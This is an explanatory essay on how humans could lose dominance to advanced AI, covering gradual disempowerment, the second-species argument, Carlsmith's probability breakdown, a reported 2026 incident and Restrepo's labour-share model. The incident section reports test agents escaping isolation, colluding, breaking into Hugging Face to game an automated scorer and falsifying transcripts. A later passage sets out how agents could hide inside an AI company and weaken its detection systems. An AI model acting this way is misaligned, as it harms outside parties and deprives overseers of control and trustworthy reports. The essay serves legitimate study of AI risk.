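# How humans could lose their dominance on Earth and other planets after advanced AI

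## What it means to be the dominant agents on a planet

Humans make most of the decisions that agents make about what happens on Earth. They choose which forests to clear, which rivers to dam, where wild animals may live, and what mines and factories produce. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), economics and philosophy now ask whether that position could pass to AI systems, and how. Some of the routes they describe are sudden and violent. Others are slower and consist of millions of ordinary business decisions that nobody would call a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slower version in detail.

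Most of this work concerns advanced AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do, at least as well and at lower cost. Cost matters because an employer has little reason to replace a person with a machine that does the same work for more money.

A group of agents is dominant on a planet if it can decide what happens to the planet's resources, even when others want something else. Beavers choose where to build their dams, but they aren't dominant, because a farmer who wants the field dry can remove them. The members of a dominant group can act separately. People's individual choices determined how much of the Earth is farmed, without any collective decision, and no other species could resist the result.

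Dominance is closely related to control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper adds that control always belongs to someone, at some level. For example, a town council can lose control of the local water supply while the national government keeps its own. The paper also argues that humans can lose control without AI gaining any. If AI systems that manage a power grid interact badly and the grid fails, people lose something they care about even though no AI has taken over.

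### Intelligence, numbers, welfare and survival

Intelligence probably made humans dominant, but being intelligent is not the same as being dominant. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it. To gain influence, the system also needs access to tools and permission to act, often for a long time. People's influence also depends on more than intelligence, since few heads of government are the most intelligent person in their country.

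Population size is an even poorer guide to dominance. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates from measurements at about 500 sites that the world's soils hold some 10<sup>19</sup> arthropods, more than a billion for every living person. Most are mites and springtails.

Welfare is harder to distinguish from dominance, because people mostly want power for what they can get with it. But a well-kept dog lives comfortably while deciding almost nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution pursues what humans want. The objection may well be right about welfare, but it doesn't address dominance.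 Under a perfectly aligned AI that nobody could overrule, people would get what they want because the AI pursued it, and if it stopped, they could not make it resume.

Humans could also survive without remaining dominant. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might remain numerous and materially prosperous but have no real influence on where civilization goes. Evidence that AI could cause one of these outcomes does not establish that it could cause the others.

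### How dominant humans are now

Farms cover 44% of the world's habitable land, or 48 million square kilometres, according to the statistics site Our World in Data. A 2010 analysis cited by the site found that people had converted 55% of all ice-free land to farms and towns by 2000. Measuring dominance by area understates human control, because it leaves out the forests and reserves that stand only because people have decided to leave them alone. It could also make livestock look dominant, since grazing land and feed crops take up 80% of farmland.

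Humans and their domesticated mammals now far outweigh wild mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon at Israel's Weizmann Institute, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute puts today's wild mammals, on land and at sea, at just 60 million tonnes, about 5% of the total. Their decline began long before industry. According to Our World in Data, the weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years.

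Humans account for only about 430 million of the 1,100 million tonnes that they and their domesticated animals weigh together, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025). The domesticated animals weigh about 50% more than the humans, and land arthropods weigh about as much as humans and livestock combined. Weight alone therefore doesn't establish dominance, but the mammal figures do show that humans prevailed when they and wild animals needed the same land.

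Energy use seems to be a better measure of dominance, since nearly everything anyone does to the physical world takes energy, but it isn't enough on its own. Humanity used about 177,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of primary energy in 2024, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that human transport uses some 30,000 TWh a year, while all wild land mammals together use about 20 TWh to move around. But they estimate that the world's fish also use about 30,000 TWh a year to swim, give or take a factor of three, and fish don't govern anything.

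Property comes closer to the definition, because an owner may decide what happens to a thing and can call on courts and police to enforce that decision. Practically everything that has an owner belongs to people, or to companies and states that people run. People also earn and spend most of the money. In the United States, Kulveit and colleagues report, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%. But property is an imperfect measure, because people can keep legal title to something after they stop making the decisions about it, like an heir who owns an estate but signs whatever the trustees put in front of him.

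Armed force settles disputes when people stop respecting property. Humans command every army and nuclear arsenal, and armies have so far needed many people to serve in them and pay for them. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could shrink in steps too subtle for anyone to detect before it is gone. For example, a commander who approves every target a system proposes, because there is no time to check, keeps formal authority but is not really choosing the targets.

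Taken together, these measures leave little doubt that humans are dominant today. In the future, the measures might give conflicting results. A more direct test, which follows from what Sienicki and Sienicki mean by meaningful agency, is whether people can, in practice, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI systems act. People can do this without supervising everything. Airline passengers, for example, do not fly the plane, but they can choose another airline, and their governments can ground the fleet.

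### What AI systems hold today

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of what the world generated, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Our World in Data. AI-focused centres used 155 TWh of this, which is about 0.5% of the world's electricity and between 0.1% and 0.2% of its primary energy. The remaining two-thirds went to centres that mainly do other things, such as email, video streaming and banking.

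The Energy Institute's total for all data centres is some 60% higher, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. The share is also growing fast. In the agency's base case, AI-focused centres will use 465 TWh in 2030, three times as much as in 2025, and some analysts consider that conservative. Data centres of all kinds already take more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

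Electricity use is an unreliable measure of what AI systems command, for much the same reason that it fails with fish. A data centre that answers people's questions uses power on their behalf, so the 0.5% overstates the resources that AI systems direct for themselves. It could also understate their influence, since a typical chatbot query takes about 0.3 watt-hours whether the user wants a recipe or advice on a national budget.

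No major legal system lets an AI system hold property in its own name. Companies, states and individuals own the chips, the trained models and the accounts through which AI systems spend money. This is a real barrier to AI dominance, though perhaps a weaker one than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may come to "effectively own themselves". A company could, for example, have human shareholders on paper while AI systems make all its decisions.

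### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative when people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence, and absolute when people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Relative disempowerment can coexist with prosperity. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while humans' share of it falls from 100% to 5%. Humans would be five times richer than before, and standard economic statistics would look very good throughout, but humans would direct only one twentieth of what the economy does. The rest might go, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, into vast computing infrastructure used for purposes no human cares about.

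This arithmetic fails for things that cannot grow a hundredfold. The supply of farmland is nearly fixed, so people with 5% of the money can expect to get roughly 5% of it if AI systems or their owners want land as much as they do. In one mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues give for absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as total output rises. Other goods could stay cheap, and Kulveit and colleagues picture people who have abundant virtual entertainment and mood-lifting drugs but cannot reliably afford what takes land or energy to make. Relative disempowerment could therefore turn into absolute disempowerment without anyone setting out to impoverish people.

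Their comparison for culture is with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are still marginal within the states around them. The comparison illustrates relative disempowerment well, though it is a little too reassuring as a forecast, because conquest, disease and the loss of land came before the present situation.

### Possible end states

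Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks when empowering AI systems would disempower humans. In Chin and colleagues' summary of his answer, AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in settling humanity's future (disenfranchisement). People could be disenfranchised without ever receiving an order from a machine. The table shows where such processes could end.

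| End state | Who decides what happens to resources | Have humans lost dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI systems, or nobody | Yes |
| Survival without influence | AI systems, while people struggle to meet basic needs | Yes; the disempowerment is absolute |
| Comfortable dependence | AI systems, while people live as well as today or better | Yes, unless people can still take the decisions back; the disempowerment is relative |
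| Shared rule | People and AI systems, with neither able to overrule the other | In part; people keep a say and lose the last word |
| Rule by a few humans through AI | A small group whose orders AI systems carry out | Not as a species, but nearly every individual has lost all share in it |

Comfortable dependence is the hardest state for the people living in it to recognise. Elections and shareholder meetings might go on as before, and AI systems might already be providing nearly everything people wanted. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation alone as disempowerment. People often delegate while keeping the means to change the rules. They become disempowered when they lose those means, and they might not find out until they tried to use them.

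If a few people ruled through AI, humans would still be dominant by the definition, but most people could lose their influence even though the AI systems remained perfectly obedient to those few. Some critics of the gradual story think this risk is the one that deserves attention. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts problems of the gradual kind at about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though this is one writer's guess rather than an estimate from data.

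Uploaded humans, whose minds would run as software after a detailed brain scan, do not fit neatly into the table. Neither do people whom implants or genetic changes have altered almost beyond recognition. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the disappearance of a species and the destruction of its future potential are different claims, and that anyone who wants successors to count as a continuation of humanity has to define continuity. If continuity depends on memory and personality, a planet run by uploads is still under human rule, even with no living member of *Homo sapiens* on it. If it requires a human body or biological descent, humans have lost that planet as completely as if AI had taken it. Whether uploads count as human might make little practical difference to the unaltered people who remained, because minds that can copy themselves could outvote and outbid them about as thoroughly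 as AI systems could.

### Speed, intent and reversibility

Arguments about how humans could lose their dominance often go wrong by failing to separate how fast the change comes, whether anyone intends it, and whether people can reverse it. In the usual picture of a takeover, AI systems quickly, deliberately and irreversibly seize decisive power against the will of the humans who held it. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people through many small steps, with no coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues describe this process as slow and unplanned, but they think it could be just as irreversible.

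Speed and intent can also combine in other ways. AI systems could deliberately pursue power over decades. A legislature could hand authority to an AI system on a date set in advance. In the grid failure described earlier, people might lose control within an afternoon without anyone intending it. An AI system could also seek power without malice. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system might seek more resources, or try to stay in operation, because either can help it complete almost any task. They also caution that this does not mean every capable AI must do so.

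How quickly people lose their position is a poor guide to whether they could recover it. They would notice a sudden seizure, and if it rested on a few data centres they might undo it within weeks. A slow loss gives them more time to respond but fewer moments when a response seems necessary, and the skills and institutions they would need may decay in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence, because people who have little influence at one date, or have failed to regain it by a later one, might still regain it after that. Anyone who predicts lock-in, a state of the world that very probably persists for a very long time once reached, has to explain why every later attempt to escape it would fail.

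## Greater capability and the sudden seizure of control

The shortest argument that humans could lose their dominance to AI starts from how they gained it over other animals. People decide what happens to gorillas because people are cleverer than gorillas, so a machine cleverer than people would decide what happens to people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Others call it the second species argument, and AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), an entry in a research group's wiki, sets it out in roughly these steps:

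1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to theirs, humans will therefore lose control over the future.
3. AI will be that species.

The entry adds that the future would then lose most of its value. A reader can reject this claim and still accept that humans would have lost control, but the steps leading to that loss of control can also be disputed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls the argument suggestive but far from airtight, and spends most of its length on a more careful case for worry.

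### What made humans dominant

More intelligent animals do not usually dominate less intelligent ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that elephants have not beaten gnats in any sense. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Less intelligent organisms have even destroyed more intelligent ones. In a sceptical 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species.

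These cases refute the idea that every increase in intelligence brings more control, but they don't rule out a threshold. Elephants and chimpanzees build very little on their grandparents' inventions, and the ability to do so might make almost no difference until a species has enough of it, and then make nearly all the difference. Only humans have crossed such a threshold, so the argument generalises from a single case, and nobody can tell from that case which of humanity's unusual abilities was responsible. The Devonian plants made no decisions, so they weren't dominant, but they do show that a species can lose its place to something with no mind.

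Grace's more serious objection is that individual intelligence isn't what makes people powerful. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his advantage to what millions of other people discovered and built, and to the banks and communications that let him coordinate with strangers. Without all that, Grace thinks, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". A machine somewhat cleverer than any one person should therefore be unable to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

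But AI systems can use culture too. Much of what humanity knows is in text that they can read, and Grace's own best guess is that they would easily beat people at extracting it and at coordinating with one another. Once a company has trained a system, it can also run as many copies as its chips allow. A hundred thousand geniuses who share everything they learn would be a society of their own, so the Manhattan Project is a reassuring comparison only if the AI is a lone genius.

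This reply answers only part of the objection. Some knowledge isn't in any text, because people pick it up from colleagues or it is implicit in the way a factory works. Much of Bob's power also depends on other people letting him do things such as own property, sign contracts and vote. Grace thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will receive no wages and that their human owners will keep the proceeds of their work. In that case, even brilliant systems might make people richer without gaining any power themselves. But people can grant AI systems these permissions, or fail to enforce restrictions on them.

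Critics also point to relations between countries. Strong states often influence weak ones but seldom wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is good evidence that a gap in power need not end in extinction, but much weaker evidence that humans would keep their dominance, because colonised peoples did lose control of their land, often for generations. They regained it from other humans, whose weapons and methods they could learn. People might not be able to catch up with AI systems this way, because the gap would come from abilities that humans cannot learn.

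Richards and colleagues object that AI isn't competing with people for resources. Because people supply its energy, chips and network cables, they expect a superintelligent system to recognise that it depends on humanity and to preserve it. They write that humans are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to humans. But people still decide which forests to clear, even though they can't live without plants. AI's dependence on people may likewise give them some leverage, but it doesn't put them in charge.

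Carlsmith himself raises what is probably the most damaging objection to the second species argument. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. They choose what to train it on and what to let it do, and they could choose not to build it. If chimpanzees had been able to choose humans' goals, they might have had little to fear from humans. So the argument gives people a reason for caution but not much more. Anyone who predicts a takeover still has to explain why systems that people designed would work against them, and why people would fail to stop the takeover.

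### From ability to takeover

Carlsmith's explanation starts from a point that Sienicki and Sienicki also make, that resources and continued operation help with almost any task. An agent that makes plans and understands how the world works will recognize this. Philosophers call this reason for seeking power instrumental, because the agent wants power as a means to something else. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking agent would try to evade efforts to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination from an industrial accident, which is only hard to clean up.

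The incentive to acquire resources and stay in operation comes mostly from goals that are distant or have no natural end. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that people will shut a system down. If its goal takes ten years, it has only about a 35% chance of running long enough to finish, so it could nearly triple its chances by making shutdown impossible. If its task takes an hour, the chance of an interruption is about 1 in 80,000, so resisting shutdown would gain it almost nothing.

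Grace doubts that many AI systems will have such goals. People make plans years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies have limited reason to train systems to plan that far. She also distinguishes a system that tends to bring something about from one that takes every opportunity to do so. She imagines a machine, made of a huge number of reflexes, that reliably tidies a house without looking for strange new ways to do it, let alone trying to improve itself or buy up the neighbourhood. Customers might well prefer such a machine, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

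This seems right about many products but is less convincing for the systems that companies want most, which take a broad objective and work out how to achieve it. The more of the strategy a customer leaves to such a system, the more chances it has to discover that gaining power would help.

Carlsmith uses an analogy with chimpanzees to explain why people might deploy an AI system that could seize power. In it, scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and give them food and entertainment in return for designing vaccines and political strategies. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, and would take power if it got them more food. In a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be intense. Politicians who refused their advice would lose elections to politicians who took it, and over time the chimpanzees would get more influence and opportunities.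 Carlsmith worries about AI systems that perform very well in every test, either because they are deceiving the testers or because the tests never present the situation in which they would seek power. A system that plainly disobeyed its makers wouldn't gain influence as the chimpanzees do, because nobody would buy it.

An AI system that seeks power may not get much of it if it is weak or has capable rivals, so scenarios of a sudden takeover also assume a rapid gain in capability. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) describes the usual mechanism. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress no longer has to wait for human researchers, and each generation of systems helps build a better one. Whoever reaches this point first could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the rest of the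 world militarily and economically.

The faster AI capability grows, the greater the advantage a group gains from being a given number of months ahead. If capability doubles every year, on whatever scale one uses, a group six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same group is 64 times as capable. Many people who expect a decisive advantage think a government or company would hold it and keep its AI under control. For the AI itself to hold the advantage, it would also have to escape its owners' control. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect humans to hold the advantage and people who expect the AI to hold it mostly agree about how powerful such systems would be, but disagree about whether anyone will learn to control them in time.

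Physical constraints would limit what a more capable AI could do. Carlsmith notes that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that much of science needs laboratories and experiments that take time however clever the scientist is. Grace adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, for example, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people already do. A system with a 64-fold lead in software might still have to wait months for a building to be finished. It could get round some of these limits by paying, persuading or blackmailing people into doing physical work, but it would then have to stop them from telling others, and it would also face defenders with AI of their own.

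Carlsmith doesn't think a takeover requires a sudden jump in capability or a single system that conquers everyone. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future even though no single person or institution rules the world. Humans could likewise lose control of theirs to many AI systems of similar ability, even if those systems compete fiercely with each other.

A bad accident becomes a takeover when people can no longer correct the system. If a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can easily shut the system down. If the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, removing it could be very hard. Amadori and colleagues write that people may also hesitate to switch off a system that runs their power grid. This obstacle would also arise under gradual disempowerment.

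Weak AI systems misbehave clumsily, so people catch them. These early failures, which Carlsmith calls warning shots, ought to help, but he gives several reasons not to rely on them. Punishing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people would detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so visible failures could become rarer while the underlying problem stayed just as bad. Some developers may also continue despite the warnings, much as emissions kept rising long after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and long after governments understood the problem.

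Carlsmith also mentions that people have refrained from cloning humans, and that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. A sufficiently frightening AI failure might likewise bring about bans that look impossible now. A fast gain in capability would do the most harm here, because it would leave less time to act between the first clear warning and a system that nobody could stop.

### A probability in six parts

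Carlsmith combined these considerations into an argument with six premises about what happens by 2070, and in April 2021 he put a probability on each. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column multiplies them together.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at acceptable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
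| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value the future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

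He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not revise the separate figures. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

Carlsmith's last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, does not affect whether humans lose their dominance. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats disempowerment and catastrophe as separate claims. Without the last premise, Carlsmith's original estimate is 5.4%. Companies now compete to build AI agents, so it would be hard to argue in 2026 that the incentives are missing. Someone who was sure of both the incentives and the existence of sufficiently capable systems by 2070, and who kept the rest of his 2021 numbers, would put the probability of permanent disempowerment at about 10%.

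That figure is still calculated from one person's guesses. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. People are reluctant to give any one premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the total down. The total could also be too low because the conclusion could come true without every premise holding. Carlsmith concedes that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. The breakdown is more useful than the total because two people who disagree about AI takeover can use the table to find out whether they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems or about how well the world would respond to unsafe ones.

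### Unauthorised action in 2026

Amadori and colleagues report that AI systems had already used hacking and blackmail to preserve themselves in staged tests. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked a real target during a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, it ran the agents in an environment cut off from the internet and disabled certain safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

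*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Without any human telling them to, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

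Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They were trying to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their reason for taking control of another company's computers was instrumental, since it was a means to passing a test. The attack also weakens Grace's point about short-term goals, because the agents broke into another company even though their tasks would be over within days. Short-term goals may still give a system less reason to keep what it takes.

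The agents also pooled their knowledge, as expected from the reply to the objection about culture. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances so that the others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a long time. Refusals by individual agents didn't protect anyone, because other agents carried on in place of those that objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (2026).

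People were slow to correct the problem. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that a team at the company had noticed agents reaching the internet in May, and that OpenAI now accepts it could have responded sooner to early signs. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues also found parts that agents had falsified. The falsifications were small and were meant for the scorer rather than for human investigators, but investigators read the same transcripts.

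All this is strong evidence that capable agents will act without authorisation, and in large groups, when it helps them with a task, but poor evidence that they could hold on to power. By the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and the attack lost momentum. OpenAI still owned the machines and decided what to train next. The investigators' account contains no sign that the agents acquired their own supply of computing power or money, although it covers events only up to 13 July.

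Engadget concludes that safeguards failed in a research setting and that rogue agents are not about to take over everything. OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Both points are fair, but they are limited reassurance about the next system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve the problem as agents improve.

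Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, is far more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, they might gain control of its operations and its future AI. Governments and armies might by then depend on those systems, which would allow the agents to seize power by force.

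Cotra's 50% is better read as a sign of her alarm than as a measurement, because nobody has a scale for progress toward a takeover. Her sequence is more useful because it shows what the July incident lacked. Every stage after the first requires the company to keep supplying computing power while it overlooks or tolerates what the agents are doing. Given OpenAI's record, a company could plausibly overlook such an operation for weeks. It is much less plausible that it would do so for years, unless the agents had become much better at hiding. Cotra says the agents in the July incident weren't trying very hard to hide, and she worries that later ones will.

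### Subservient machines and normal technology

Some prominent researchers think the scenario is misconceived. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of experts' estimates of the chance that humans go extinct after losing control of superintelligent AI. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, puts the chance at 0%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the study of the problem, puts it at more than 95%.

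LeCun argues that the desire to dominate has little to do with intelligence. Humans want status and power because they evolved as social animals, and a machine will have no such drive unless engineers give it one. He expects engineers to build systems whose objectives and guardrails keep them subservient, so that people will work with smarter machines much as managers work with staff who are smarter than they are.

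This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but it doesn't address instrumental reasons for seeking control. OpenAI's agents had no evolutionary history of fighting for status, yet trying to pass a test was enough to lead to the incident. LeCun could reasonably answer that the incident discredits today's training methods but not his proposal, which is for a different kind of system with guardrails built into its design. His confidence would then depend on which kind of system companies actually build.

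Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, make a different argument, which they call "AI as normal technology". They argue that AI, like electricity, may transform society, but over decades, because businesses, laws and habits change much more slowly than inventions appear. They also argue that a highly capable system can still have little power, and they expect people to withhold important decisions from systems that haven't proved reliable in minor ones. They think familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and restricted access can reduce much of the remaining risk, even if nobody ever perfects alignment.

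Their view is one version of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, but they don't expect it to let one party defeat all others, and they think people will continue to take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Richards and colleagues give a reason to think people would have time to react. Before AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the repair of all of them. Each step would be visible and take a long time, and people could intervene at any of them.

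The events of July 2026 give this view some support. The agents exploited ordinary lapses in computer security, and the remedies OpenAI has announced, according to Avcioglu, are equally ordinary: tighter network restrictions, more isolated testing, stronger access controls and better monitoring. But the incident also exposes a gap in the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people to decide when a system has earned more power, and these agents took access that nobody had granted. They did so during a test, before the more capable of the two models had been released. Carlsmith had allowed for this possibility in 2021, calling it unintentional deployment.

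Slow adoption still offers real protection against a sudden seizure of control, because a system that escaped today would need people to do most physical work. That protection weakens as adoption spreads. Carlsmith observes that an AI system could control automated factories, vehicles and power grids much more easily than ones that depend on human workers, so each industry that businesses automate for ordinary reasons adds to the infrastructure that an AI system could later use to take over.

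## Work, income and ownership when machines do the work

People could also lose their place in the economy without any AI system breaking a rule. If nearly every business replaces its workers with cheaper machines, people can no longer gain much influence by working, even if the businesses fully control the machines. Their remaining influence has to come from what they own or what the law guarantees them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how wages could become an insignificant share of the economy even if pay doesn't fall.

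### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that machines can eventually do every kind of valuable work if they have enough compute, the computing capacity AI systems run on, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. The first assumption includes physical work, because computers can control machinery. He doesn't assume that replacing people is always worthwhile. A machine that matched the best human therapists might need so much compute that its owner would rather use that compute for something else.

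Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if keeping the amount of it fixed would eventually stop economic growth or make its price rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it and without its price rising beyond some limit. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics might be supplementary.

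Suppose only people repaired power lines. As compute expanded, the rest of the economy would grow and repair crews would become scarcer relative to everything that depended on them. Their wages would rise until machines could do the job for less. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so in the long run machines do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may work alongside machines, and may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves.

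This changes how people and machines combine. Today a crew with better equipment repairs more lines, so additional machines usually make each worker more valuable. Once machines can do the whole job by themselves, workers and machines simply add to each other's output. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers are alike, let *L* be the number of workers, *q* the compute it takes to replace one of them, and *Q* the economy's total compute. The workers then contribute as much as *qL* units of compute would, and output is

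*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *qL*),

where *A* is what one unit of compute produces. Output is therefore linear in compute and labour. One more worker adds *Aq*, and in a competitive market that is also the wage. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead, and one who paid less would lose the worker to a rival. Total wages are *AqL*, so the labour share, the fraction of income paid for human work, is *qL*/(*Q* + *qL*).

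The table starts from the point at which the economy has exactly as much compute as it would take to replace every worker.

| Doublings of compute | Compute, as a multiple of what would replace all workers | Labour share | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 16.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 512.5 | 1 |

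No worker's pay falls in this example, but output grows more than five hundredfold and the whole increase goes to the owners of compute. If all the workers stayed at home, output would fall by half at the start but by only 0.1 per cent after ten doublings. Restrepo's title refers to this small loss. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that "we would not be missed" in the economy he describes.

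Better software has the same effect on the labour share as more hardware, because halving the compute needed for a given amount of work (*q*) changes the share exactly as much as doubling the total compute (*Q*). If the improvement applies equally to every job, wages don't change, since each unit of compute also produces twice as much. If it applies to only one job, people with that skill earn less.

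Supplementary work might give people familiar and meaningful jobs, but it doesn't prevent labour's share of income from collapsing. Waiters, for example, might keep their jobs because there are enough of them to keep their pay below the cost of a machine. If their pay rose above that cost, restaurants would buy machines instead.

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they would have in an economy without advanced AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. An extended version, in which machines also do scientific research, implies that wages keep rising. If compute grew by 30% a year, and new ideas became harder to find at a plausible rate, output might grow by 45% a year and wages by 15%. Labour's share of income would still tend to zero, so people would be disempowered in relative terms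 even as they got richer every year.

The transition to an automated economy could be much rougher than the end state. If machines can already do a job but compute is scarce, businesses automate gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, a breakthrough can suddenly cut pay in an occupation. Just before the breakthrough, workers in that occupation may earn exceptionally high wages because their work is badly needed and machines can't yet do it.

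### Objections from the discussants

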